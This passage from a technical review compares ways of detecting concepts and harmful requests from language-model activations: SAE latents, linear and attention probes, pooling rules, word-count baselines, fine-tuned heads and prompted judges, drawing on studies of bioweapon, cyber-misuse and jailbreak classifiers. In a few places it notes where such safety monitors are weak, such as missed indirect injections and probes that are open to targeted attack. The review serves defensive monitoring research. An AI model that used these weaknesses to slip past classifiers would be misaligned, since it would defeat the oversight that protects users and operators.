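Difference-in-means and the linear probe perform almost equally well. Each leads by about 0.02 at one of the two layers of the larger model, so the average difference of 0.002 means little. Both beat the SAE latents in all four settings. On average, difference-in-means puts about 6% of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 8% for the latent chosen with labels and about 30% for the latent chosen by description.

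PCA, which here takes the direction along which the positive examples vary most, does worst of the six. Finding a direction through the activations takes little compute, but finding a good one depends on contrasting positives with negatives. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) finds that the choice between difference-in-means and RepE, a related method that normalises each pair of examples, changes AUROC by about 0.15, while the choice of pooling rule changes it by about 0.016.

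Different models wrote AxBench's positives and ordinary negatives, so any method that uses the labels could gain some AUROC by detecting GPT-4o-mini's style. This includes selecting a latent by label, if the dictionary has a latent for that style. A latent chosen by its description doesn't get this advantage, which may explain part of its deficit.

### Choosing a latent with labels

The two SAE rows differ in how the latent was chosen. One uses the latent whose description supplied the concept. The other uses the latent with the highest AUROC on the 144 labeled training texts, out of 16,384 at layer 20 of the smaller model. Choosing with labels raises the average from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary therefore often contains a good detector, but choosing a latent by its description misses it.

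The score of 0.695 therefore measures the whole procedure of relying on feature descriptions. It is the relevant score for someone who has no labelled examples and hopes to find a ready-made detector in a dictionary. Someone with labels could get 0.917, but could also get 0.942 by subtracting one average from another.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the remaining gap of 0.025 comes from choosing from a fixed list instead of building a direction for each concept. Rumbelow groups activations into clusters without labels, then uses the AxBench training texts to pick one cluster for each concept. A text's score is the highest cosine similarity between any of its token activations and the cluster's average activation.

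At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the best set of clusters, which has only 5,796, scores 0.937. This is much closer to difference-in-means (0.946) than to the label-selected SAE latent (0.911). A set of 686 clusters scores 0.919. A fixed list can therefore score nearly as well as a direction fitted to each task, so the SAE's shortfall probably has more to do with what its latents compute than with its being a fixed list. The threshold may be one cause, because a latent gives zero to every token below its threshold, while cosine similarity gives every token a graded score.

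Rumbelow tried five cluster resolutions and two ways of representing each cluster. The 0.937 is the best of those ten test scores, so it slightly overstates the method's performance. Still, four of the five resolutions beat 0.911 when using the cluster average. Using a single real activation instead works much less well, and only the finest resolution beats the SAE latent.

### Counting words

A bag-of-words classifier predicts a text's label from how often each word occurs, ignoring word order. For the concept about mathematical roots, it might learn positive weights for "root", "square" and "equation". It doesn't use activations, so its score shows how well vocabulary alone can solve the task.

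On AxBench, bag-of-words averages 0.914 and the label-selected latent 0.917, and each scores higher in two of the four settings. The hard negatives were meant to keep word counts from working this well, but a passage about tree roots also mentions soil and leaves, and a word counter can use those words. AxBench therefore provides almost no evidence that a single latent detects meaning beyond vocabulary. Difference-in-means beats bag-of-words in every setting, by 0.009 to 0.051, so the activations contain some useful information that word counts miss, or at least make the classification easier to learn from 144 texts.

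Matching the word counter's score doesn't prove that a latent responds to individual words, and testing that requires changing the text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests latents that seem to detect reasoning in Gemma 3 4B. It takes 100 latents that are more active on reasoning text than on other text, ranked by AUROC, and inserts tokens associated with each latent into text without reasoning. Based on the results, it classifies 59 latents as token-driven, 18 as partially token-driven and 18 as weakly token-driven. The other five appeared to depend on context. A token-driven latent could score well as a "reasoning detector" by responding to words such as "therefore".

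For some tasks, a classifier should respond to specific words. A filter for a list of banned product names only needs to detect those names, and a word counter would use less compute than a language model with an SAE. Activations can even be a worse input than word counts. For concepts such as hedging and causation, Agarwal made negatives by taking a positive passage and removing or replacing the words that mark the concept. Linear probes on activations averaged over each passage performed near chance, perhaps because changing a few words has little effect on an average over 300 to 500 tokens. A word counter could check for the missing words directly.

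The word-count baseline is most informative when someone claims that an SAE classifier detects something abstract, such as harmful intent. If a bag-of-words classifier scores just as well, the test data can't support that claim, and the researcher needs examples in which the vocabulary doesn't predict whether the concept is present.

### How AxBench pooled its scores

*AxBench* is inconsistent about how it pools scores over tokens. Its detection formula, its rule for using labels to choose latents, and an appendix all specify the maximum, but its description of the detection experiment says the scores were averaged. Wu and colleagues more likely used the maximum. Rumbelow, who reports following *AxBench*'s evaluation procedure, also uses the maximum.

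*AxBench* computes the difference-in-means vector by averaging over all tokens in the positive and negative texts. If it then scores a text by its single highest token, this mismatch could hurt difference-in-means. The maximum would better suit an SAE latent that fires on a few relevant words. If anything, it should favour the SAE, which makes the SAE's worse result more convincing. Averaging token scores could instead favour difference-in-means, by diluting a latent that fires on two tokens out of a hundred.

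### The case for the SAE

Wu and colleagues list the quality of the concept descriptions as a caveat. For a mislabelled latent, like the Italian one described as detecting researchers' names, AxBench would generate texts about the wrong concept, and the latent would fail to detect them. This is a good objection to treating 0.695 as a measure of how well the latents classify. The objection is weaker for 0.917, because the search with labels can replace the described latent with a better one. Even then, a bad description can name a concept that no latent represents, while difference-in-means can build a direction for whatever the labelled texts have in common. But people who need a classifier usually bring their own concept, and the dictionary may not have a latent for that either.

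Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal in May 2026. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They matched each tag to latents whose firing predicted it, discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, and removed latents that seemed unlikely to influence the model's output. They kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. To test a pair, they held the latent at a high value while Gemma 2 9B answered 20 instructions. A language model then graded whether the answers were fluent, followed the instructions and included the tag's concept.

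On several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small number of added weights, and far better than SAE latents had in AxBench. They still steered less well than prompting the model to include the concept. Filtering latents had also helped in an earlier attempt by Arad and colleagues. On the steering leaderboard in Stanford NLP's *AxBench* repository, their filtered latents score 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers of Gemma 2 9B, on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for unfiltered latents and 0.322 and 0.158 for difference-in-means.

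Jørgensen and Hansen selected latents better than AxBench did, but they also changed other parts of the experiment. They tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas they describe AxBench as using one setting for all. Their tags were simpler than AxBench's descriptions, and prompting also scored better with them. They kept only the concepts that the dictionary represented best, while AxBench scores all 500. Their results show that some latents steer well, but a user with a particular concept in mind may not find one for it. The method also did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

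These steering results don't show how the selected latents would compare with difference-in-means as detectors, because how well a method steers is weak evidence of how well it detects. The AxBench linear probe is one of the best detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.940, but the worst method on the steering leaderboard, with an average of 0.098. Choosing SAE latents by description or with labels gives nearly identical steering scores (0.165 and 0.157) but very different detection scores (0.695 and 0.917). Jørgensen and Hansen's tagged posts would be good material for the missing detection test, which would involve choosing a latent and computing a difference-in-means vector from the same posts, then scoring both on held-out posts.

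## Pooling across tokens and trained classification heads

Several of the best results for SAE classifiers come from studies in which the SAE classifier used every token and its baseline used only the last one. The model's attention layers copy information from earlier in the text into the last token's activation, but they learned to copy what helps predict the next word, so a sign of spam in the second sentence may not reach the end. A classifier that uses the second sentence's tokens directly has an advantage that doesn't depend on the SAE.

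### Pooling before or after the classifier

A researcher can pool the inputs and then classify the result, or classify each token and then pool the scores. With an average, the order makes no difference to a linear classifier: averaging the activations and multiplying by $w$ gives the same number as multiplying each activation by $w$ and averaging the results. With a maximum, the order matters. Let $x_{t,i}$ be the value of input $i$ at token $t$, where an input is either a latent or a coordinate of the raw activation. The scores are then

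$$s_{\text{before}} = \sum_i w_i \max_t x_{t,i}, \qquad s_{\text{after}} = \max_t \sum_i w_i\, x_{t,i}$$

In $s_{\text{before}}$, each input can take its value from a different token. Suppose a prompt names a pathogen in its first sentence and asks about aerosols in its last, and a different latent fires for each. If both latents reach 3 and have a weight of 1, pooling first gives a score of 6. Pooling the token scores gives only 3, the same as for a prompt that mentions only the pathogen. Pooling first can therefore detect combinations spread over a text. It can also produce false alarms, since a long message about flu in one paragraph and spray paint in another might also score 6.

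For a classifier that thresholds a single latent, the order is irrelevant because there is nothing to combine.

### Why the maximum suits latents better than coordinates

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and spam shows up as a large value of $h_1 - h_2$ at some token. Here are two emails of three tokens each:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Maximum of each coordinate | Highest $h_1 - h_2$ |
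|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | (2, −2) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 4 |
| Ordinary | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 |

Taking the maximum of each coordinate makes the two emails identical, so no classifier can tell them apart. The evidence for spam was a low value of $h_2$, and the maximum replaced it with a higher value from another token. A latent that computes $h_1 - h_2$ and has a threshold of 2 would keep the evidence, because its maximum would be 4 on the spam and 0 on the ordinary email.

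The same problem arises in less extreme cases. Training does little to align properties such as "spam" with individual coordinates of the residual stream, so researchers say the residual stream has no privileged basis. A property usually corresponds to a direction that combines many coordinates, some with negative signs, and taking each coordinate's maximum separately does not preserve that combination. SAE training, by contrast, picks directions along which large values are rare, and a latent is zero when it is off. Its maximum over a text can therefore be read as how strongly it fired at its peak.

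Tillman and Mossing also found, on GPT-4o, that taking the maximum over tokens greatly improved their classifiers on SAE latents and made their probes on raw activations worse. Applying the maximum to both inputs therefore handicaps the raw-activation baseline. Tyagi and Heimersheim apply four rules (mean, maximum, last token and a softmax-weighted sum) to both latents and raw activations. The comparison is fair if readers use the best rule for each input, but much less fair if they use the maximum for both.

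Tillman and Mossing also max-pooled the encoder's values before the activation function had set any of them to zero. Classification was about as good as with the usual latents. These values are linear functions of the activation, so sparsity can't explain why the max-pooled classifier worked. The classifier needed a large set of useful directions, about 1,000, along which to take a maximum.

### How much the rule matters without an SAE

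Averaging is a safer rule for raw activations, but it dilutes a signal that occurs in only a few tokens. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, work out by how much in a simplified model. A text has $L$ tokens, each a vector of random noise with variance 1 in every direction. Positive texts also contain a signal of strength $\theta$ in $R$ tokens at unpredictable positions. Averaging shrinks the signal to $\theta R / L$ and the noise to $1/\sqrt{L}$, which leaves a signal-to-noise ratio of

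$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\theta R}{\sqrt{L}}$$

If the number of tokens carrying the signal stays small and fixed as texts get longer, a classifier trained on the token average needs $\theta$ to grow like $\sqrt{L}$ to keep working. A classifier that learns which tokens to weigh needs a $\theta$ only slightly above $\sqrt{2\log L}$, which is roughly the size of the largest of $L$ random noise values. With 1,000 tokens, $\sqrt{L}$ is about 32 and $\sqrt{2\log L}$ is about 3.7.

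If half the texts are positive, and each positive text has a signal of strength 5 in one of its 1,000 tokens, even the best classifier on the token average is wrong 47% of the time, barely better than guessing. Someone who knew the right direction and flagged any text with a token above 4 along it would be wrong about 9% of the time.

Real tokens aren't independent, and the best pooling rule depends on where the model represents the property. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared three ways of scoring a text with probes on raw activations. Using the highest-scoring token was worse than using the last token in all six combinations of concept and model, by as much as 0.10 AUROC for truthfulness, perhaps because a statement's truth often isn't settled until its final words and a maximum over earlier tokens mostly adds noise. For sentiment, averaging the activations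 was better than using the last token by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

The ranking is different for detecting high-stakes conversations. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a mean-pooled logistic regression scored 0.993 and an attention probe, which learns how to weigh the tokens, scored 0.996 on data like their training data. On conversations from another source, the mean-pooled probe scored 0.774, the attention probe 0.755, and two last-token probes 0.687 and 0.686. A last-token probe may miss much of the evidence, because whether a conversation is high-stakes can depend on details anywhere in it.

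The gap of almost 0.09 between the mean-pooled and last-token probes is about six times the average gap of 0.015 between logistic regression and SAE probes when both read only the last token. Pooling mattered less in Agarwal's PoolBench, where the choice of rule changed AUROC by about 0.016. But a study that gives its two classifiers different pooling rules can easily produce a gap bigger than any effect of the SAE.

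### Anthropic's first comparison

The argument over pooling goes back to the preliminary report by Bricken and colleagues on prompts about bioweapons. For both a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, they trained classifiers on synthetic prompts, using either the last token or the maximum over the prompt, and tested them on several synthetic datasets and one set of human-written prompts.

Max-pooled latents beat raw activations on every synthetic dataset. The lead was slight on the small model, and Bricken and colleagues say max-pooling made it possible. On the human-written prompts, however, last-token classifiers did better than max-pooled ones on the small model, and raw activations slightly outperformed latents on Claude 3 Sonnet.

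Bricken and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ, but they suggest overfitting. Taking the maximum over a prompt leaves about 100 times as many latents active as reading one token does, so the regression has many more ways to fit quirks of the synthetic data. For example, they found a large weight towards "harmless" on a latent that fires on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italic headers. Taking the maximum lets a latent like this affect the score wherever the instruction appears in the prompt.

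If this explanation is right, pooling caused both the win on synthetic data and the loss on human prompts. The experiment can't confirm this, because the baseline was limited to the same two pooling rules, and one of them suits raw coordinates badly. Bricken and colleagues recognised that both rules discard information and suggested trying attention-based pooling for latents and raw activations.

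### Attention probes

An attention probe learns two directions in the residual stream. One, $q$, determines how much weight each token gets, and the other, $v$, gives the token's score:

$$a_t = \frac{e^{q^\top h_t}}{\sum_{u} e^{q^\top h_u}}, \qquad s = \sum_t a_t\, v^\top h_t$$

The weights $a_t$ are positive and add up to 1. Suppose a text has three tokens for which $v^\top h_t$ is −1, 4 and −1, and $q^\top h_t$ is 0, 3 and 0. The middle token gets a weight of 0.91 and the others 0.045 each, so the text scores 3.5. Mean pooling would give 0.67, and using only the last token would give −1. If $q$ is zero, every token gets the same weight and the attention probe becomes a mean-pooled linear probe. If $q$ is very large, nearly all the weight goes to a single token.

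The probe has only twice as many weights as a linear probe, about 7,000 for Gemma 2 9B, and it never uses the coordinates separately. That makes it a better match for max-pooled latents than the maximum of raw coordinates. The match is still imperfect because a single attention probe has one set of token weights and reads one direction, whereas 128 max-pooled latents can take their values from 128 different positions. An SAE classifier could beat an attention probe for that reason alone. A probe with several attention heads, each with its own $q$ and $v$, would be a natural check.

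Kantamneni and colleagues used attention probes to re-examine the Anthropic result. Section by section, the SAE probe's win rate over the baseline went as follows:

| SAE probes | Baselines | Datasets won by the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over the text, $k = 128$ | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum | Last token or attention probe | 8.7% |

In the bottom row, the pooling rule is chosen by validation AUROC for both the SAE and the baseline. The percentages correspond to one, nine and four wins across the 46 datasets with listed scores. Pooling therefore raised the SAE's wins from one to nine without any change to the dictionary, but the count fell to four when the baseline also had access to the whole text.

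On one hate-speech dataset, last-token logistic regression scores 0.722, the best SAE probe about 0.79, and the attention probe 0.812. The SAE probe looks like a clear success only when the attention probe is left out of the comparison. For classifying whether a New York place name is in Manhattan, last-token regression scores 0.780, the best SAE probe about 0.80, and the attention probe 0.872. On a dataset of happy tweets, the best SAE probe and the attention probe both score about 0.85, compared with 0.787 for last-token regression, so a max-pooled SAE probe can sometimes match the attention probe.

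Attention probes beat last-token logistic regression on 18 of the 46 datasets, lose on 21 and tie on seven to three decimal places. Most of the losses are small, but a study that used only attention probes as its baseline would make the SAE look better on those 21 datasets. Choosing between the two baselines by validation score avoids this when there is enough data.

Attention probes have to learn which tokens matter, which is harder with little data. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that attention probes had lower AUROC on spam when trained on a few positive examples and many negatives. The probes often caught a high share of positives when the training classes were balanced. Attention probes also raised too many false alarms on long inputs, so *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) replaces the softmax with a maximum.

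### Sums of latents against the last token

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about SAE classifiers. They tested an early, a middle and a late layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The tasks included detecting toxic text, harmful prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

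Their preferred method sums each latent's values over all the tokens and records a 1 if the sum exceeds 1 and a 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then uses the ones and zeros for every latent. For any latent whose value is above 1 when it fires, the input records whether it fired anywhere in the text. The result resembles a bag of words, with latents in place of words.

The SAE classifiers reached F1 scores above 0.8, averaged over classes, and often beat both baselines. One baseline was a linear probe on the last token's activation. The other was TF-IDF, a version of bag-of-words that gives less weight to common words. It used the whole text but not the language model. Neither baseline shows how well a probe could have done with the model's activations across the whole text. The linear probe's best score on each task was used, which makes it a stronger baseline, but a good choice of layer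 can't make up for leaving out the other tokens' activations.

The advantage might also come from turning latents into ones and zeros. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this in their multi-token experiment, using the same cut-off of 1 but taking a maximum instead of a sum beforehand, and performance got worse. This is evidence against it as a general improvement, though it might still help with summed latents, whose values grow with the length of the text. Training mean-pooled and attention probes on Gallifant and colleagues' datasets would be a first step towards separating these explanations.

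### Prompted probing

Tillman and Mossing use the language model to pool information across tokens. Their method, prompted probing, adds a yes-or-no question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and applies a linear probe to the activation at the last token of the extended text. The model doesn't need to write an answer, but to predict one, its attention layers have to move the relevant evidence from the passage to the final position, where the probe can use it.

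They compared three main methods on GPT-4o:

- a linear probe on the last token of the unmodified passage;
- a logistic regression on about 1,000 SAE latents, each pooled by its maximum over the unmodified passage;
- a linear probe on the last token after the added question.

The tasks were detecting harassment and violence in 2,610 expert-labelled passages, recognising wrong answers to factual questions, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The SAE classifier and prompted probing generally beat the plain last-token probe. Prompted probing needed the fewest labelled examples, but the SAE classifier performed similarly when examples were plentiful.

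On this basis, Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE classifiers over raw activations when there isn't enough compute to process an added question. But the plain probe in that comparison uses only the last token's activations, and the moderation passages are often hundreds of tokens long. They tried two ways of pooling raw activations over the whole text. Taking the maximum of each coordinate across tokens reduced performance, as did averaging the activations after scaling them to equal norm. They did not test an attention probe, which might have closed the gap, as it often did for Kantamneni and colleagues.

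Two further results suggest that pooling accounts for much of the SAE's lead. When Tillman and Mossing added the question and used SAE latents to detect harassment, the classifier did no better than max-pooled latents without the question. If the dictionary and the question supplied different kinds of information, combining them should have helped. On film reviews with few training examples, max-pooled latents did worse than the plain last-token probe, and SAE classifiers that read only the last token did better than max-pooled ones. Tillman and Mossing conclude that max-pooling hurt performance there because the last token of a review already carries most of the signal and the other tokens mainly add noise.

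Prompted probing pools information across tokens, and the question can also make the model compute something it wouldn't otherwise have computed. It takes more compute than pooling alone, because the model has to process the passage again in a new format, followed by the question. Putting the question at the end reduces the compute needed to check for many kinds of content, since the model can process the passage once and then only the short ending for each kind. Adding a question before the passage as well gave slightly better results, but it meant the model had to reprocess the passage for each kind.

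### From small heads to fine-tuned models

A linear probe is the smallest kind of classification head. Larger heads have more weights to fit to the labels, and each tests a different explanation for why an SAE classifier succeeds.

| Baseline | What the labels train | What an SAE win would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron or boosted trees on one activation | A nonlinear function of that activation | The SAE classifier wins only because its thresholds make it nonlinear |
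| Attention probe | Which tokens to weigh and one direction to read | It wins only because it reads the whole text |
| Fine-tuned last layer | Roughly 200 million weights in a model like Gemma 2 9B | Labels could have turned the model's own last layer into a better detector |
| Fully fine-tuned small model | Every weight of a separate model | A small dedicated model would have done the job as well |

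These baselines can't be strictly ranked by strength. Kantamneni and colleagues' multilayer perceptrons and boosted trees use only the last token, so they can miss evidence that a much simpler attention probe finds. A max-pooled SAE classifier is nonlinear and uses the whole text. Even if it beats one baseline that is only nonlinear and another that only uses the whole text, a head with both properties might still match it. A small neural network that scores every token, with attention then combining the scores, would be a suitable test.

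The two fine-tuned baselines are more demanding, because training can change how the model processes the text. A fine-tuned last layer can compare tokens and compute properties that no linear probe could read from the original activations, so an SAE classifier may lose to it even if the dictionary contains everything that was linearly available. If the SAE classifier wins with the same training data, that is strong evidence that its fixed list of latents was a good starting point, although the fine-tuned layer might have overfitted, which can easily happen when 200 million weights are trained on 20 labelled examples.

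A win over a small fine-tuned model is harder to attribute to the SAE, since the SAE classifier also draws on a much larger language model. A linear probe on the same large model might have won too. The comparison is mainly useful to someone deciding which detector to run. Tillman and Mossing didn't test fine-tuning, but they mention that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on the moderation tasks. That model's training dataset was different and larger, so the result is weak evidence about which method makes better use of the same labels.

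Gallifant and colleagues excluded fine-tuned models as less interpretable. That is reasonable for a study of interpretable classifiers, but their results can't support a claim that SAE classifiers are the best available detectors of toxic text.

### Reusing a large model's representations

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, compares probes, a fine-tuned last layer and separate fine-tuned models on detecting prompts that seek help with biological weapons. The team wanted to detect these prompts without running a large separate classifier. They did not test an SAE, but their results show how strong non-SAE baselines can be on a task close to the one Bricken and colleagues studied.

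The training data were about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. Many were disguised, for instance by translation, a cipher or a jailbreak template. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions in familiar and new disguises, and 2,500 prompts that human testers had used to get harmful answers from Claude models. Many of the harmless test prompts look harmful, so false alarms are more likely than in ordinary use.

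All the classifiers used models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The largest stood in for the model that the classifier protects. Four smaller models, needing about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% of its compute, served as separate classifiers after fine-tuning. Cunningham and colleagues also trained three linear probes on the largest model:

- The mean probe averages the activations over the prompt, in training and in testing.
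- The EMA probe is trained in the same way but tested differently. It scores each token separately, smooths the scores with an exponential moving average, and takes the highest smoothed value.
- The suffix probe uses prompted probing, with an added question about biological harm.

The moving average gives half the weight to the current token's score $s_t$ and half to the running value:

$$\mathrm{EMA}_t = 0.5\, s_t + 0.5\, \mathrm{EMA}_{t-1}, \qquad \mathrm{EMA}_0 = 0$$

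One token with a score of 1 among zeros raises the EMA to 0.5, and three in a row raise it to 0.875. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the plain averages would be 0.001 and 0.003. The EMA probe can therefore detect a short harmful passage in a long prompt, while a single odd token affects it less than it would affect a maximum.

For the fine-tuned head, the researchers retrained only the largest model's last layer, so that it completed a sentence after the added question with "harmful" or "not". The protected model could still use its original last layer to write answers.

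Their metric was a log-space AUROC, which covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives equal weight to equal ratios, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. A classifier that catches 50% of harmful prompts throughout the lower range and 90% throughout the upper one would average 0.70 on the log scale. On an ordinary scale it would average 0.86, because the upper range is ten times as wide. Classifiers that work when few false alarms are acceptable therefore score higher on the log-space metric.

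| Classifier on the largest model | Added compute (illustrative) | Detection performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below the separate 0.6% model |
| EMA probe | 0.1% | Between the separate 2% and 9% models |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the separate 2% and 9% models |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Slightly above the separate 25% model |

The mean and EMA probes differ only in how they pool at test time, yet the mean probe does worse than the smallest separate model, while the EMA probe does better than a model more than three times that size. Beating the mean probe on these prompts would therefore be very weak evidence for an SAE classifier. The suffix probe is the appropriate baseline for the retrained layer, since both use the added question and leave the earlier layers unchanged. Training a whole layer instead of a single direction, on 70,000 examples, improved performance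 from roughly that of a 2% model to that of a 25% model.

Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve results further. This suggests that the large model's representations already contained most of what the task required, and that one layer was enough to use it.

The retrained layer compared less favourably on data similar to its training set, where its loss was much higher than that of fully trained models with the same test performance and close to that of much smaller models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features from a larger model generalise better to unfamiliar prompts, an advantage that doesn't show up on the training distribution. If they had compared classifiers only on synthetic prompts from the same source, they could have ranked them quite differently.

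The classifiers that use little compute can also work as a first filter that passes suspicious prompts to the fully fine-tuned largest model. Using the EMA probe or the retrained layer as the filter cut compute by more than a factor of ten without significantly reducing performance.

The costs in the table are rough because Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models confidential. More training data or distillation from a larger model could improve the separate models. The human testers had been attacking other classifiers on other Claude models, so someone who targeted the probes directly might find prompts that get past them. Cunningham and colleagues note that probes could be easier to attack because they are part of the model under attack.

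## Production classifiers and prompted language models

Most of the baselines so far use the same activations as the SAE classifier. They help show whether the SAE adds anything, but not whether classifying activations is a good idea. A company that wants to block dangerous requests could instead download a moderation model, or ask a language model whether each request is dangerous. If one of these works better at an acceptable cost, it matters little in practice that the SAE classifier beat a linear probe. A claim of practical use therefore needs a comparison with a method that doesn't rely on the model's activations.

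One baseline is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned for moderation. *NExT-Guard* (2026) lists Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma as representative examples and notes that their developers fine-tuned them to predefined safety policies. Another is a prompted language model, often called a judge, which gets written instructions and the text to classify but no training on the task. Some fields also have an established specialist tool.

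### What a fair comparison requires

A guard model's definition of harm may not match the one behind the test labels. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested Llama Guard on several kinds of malicious prompt. It caught 97% of openly harmful requests but only 27% of indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or documents that a model processes. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 65% of the harmful requests and 53% of the injections at a similar false-positive rate. Llama Guard's developers didn't build it to find injections, so its 27% is weak evidence of how well a guard model with the right policy would do.

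Access to training data can matter as much. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, trained linear probes on 500 examples from each domain they tested and used 100 more to choose the layer. On finance prompts, the probes on a small Llama model reached an F1 of 0.99. Granite Guardian, a guard model used as downloaded, reached 0.875, and ShieldGemma scored zero because it caught no unsafe prompts. ShieldGemma's policy or threshold probably didn't fit these prompts. The comparison can help someone with 500 labelled examples decide whether to train a probe. Testing whether activations are better than text would require giving the guard models the same 500 examples.

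The wording of a judge's prompt acts as a crude threshold, changing how readily the judge flags an input. Fomin prompted Llama 3.1 8B in four ways to detect indirect injections, and it caught between 11% and 93% of them, with false-positive rates from 1.4% to 18.9%. A study that tried only one of these prompts would have reported a result that depended heavily on which one it used. The best prompt with a tolerable false-positive rate, 3.5%, caught 46% of injections, while the probe caught 68% at the same rate. A judge that answers yes or no has a fixed false-positive rate for each prompt, so a fair comparison adjusts the probe's threshold to match that rate.

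If the judge also wrote the test labels, it gets a perfect score by definition. If 5% of those labels are wrong, a classifier that is always right would score 95% and appear worse than the judge.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) contains a less obvious version of this problem. The researchers trained a probe on the raw activations of Beam, a large model from Reflection AI, to detect cyberattacks in conversations with AI agents. A language model had split the conversations into about a million chunks and labelled each one by answering a long series of policy questions about it. On test data, the probe caught 93% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a language model given the policy in a prompt and called once per chunk, caught 73%. The researchers set both thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations.

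The probe had learned from a million of the labeller's decisions and Kimi K3 from none, so part of the gap may come from the probe having picked up the labeller's habits. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can beat a single call to a language model without being better than the slower process that labelled its data. The probe also flagged 11% of harmless chunks, compared with 7% for Kimi K3. Its advantage was mainly in locating the harm within a conversation, since the two were almost equal on whole conversations, where the probe caught 94% of harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 93%.

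A classifier's compute and the delay it adds should be reported separately. This probe has only about 350,000 weights, so it adds almost no arithmetic, but Beam had to wait for a score before releasing each token. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe on the same GPUs as Beam, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to an extra GPU cut the loss of output to 0.6%.

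### Why a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of harmful inputs while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. A million inputs contain 100 harmful ones, of which it catches 90. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 1,090 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. In general, with a share $\pi$ of harmful inputs, a recall of $R$ and a false-positive rate of $F$, the share of correct alarms is

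$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs, 99.9% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. In use, it would have to flag no more than about one in 11,000 harmless inputs for half of its alarms to be correct.

This problem barely shows in AUROC, because the part of the curve below a false-positive rate of 0.1% contributes at most 0.001 to the area. If two classifiers differ only in that range, where one catches 90% of harmful inputs and the other 10%, their AUROCs differ by 0.0008.

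Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with three prompted language models on 1,000 harmful requests about attack techniques and 750 harmless security questions. The probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.962 against 0.948 to 0.957 for the language models. When they counted only false-positive rates below 10%, all three language models did better than the probe. At the stricter of two thresholds fixed on other data, the probe caught 68% of the harmful requests and flagged 15 of the 750 harmless questions. The language model GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62% and flagged two.

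Two false alarms are too few to estimate a rate well, a common problem with rare events. In another of their tests, GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate reached 0.12%. At that rate, even with 90% recall, only 7% of alarms in the example above would be correct.

Low precision may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check. Suppose a slower classifier checks the 1,090 alarms and confirms 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 89% of the remaining alarms are correct, and the slower classifier processes only about 0.1% of the inputs. This calculation is optimistic, because the second classifier is more likely to flag a harmless input if the first one did.

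### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026, compares probes with prompted models on a task that Google faces, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use raw activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the prompted models are three Gemini 2.5 models, each prompted to classify the request. The study didn't test an SAE classifier, but one used in production would compete with probes and prompted models like these.

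Its main metric is a weighted average of error rates on several test sets. False alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks, and false alarms on harmless security questions count less than either. All the test sets differ from the training data in some way.

| Classifier | Weighted error | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
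| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Attention probe, long training prompts included | 2.38% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 2.53% | 0.1% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe, no long training prompts | 3.53% | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% |
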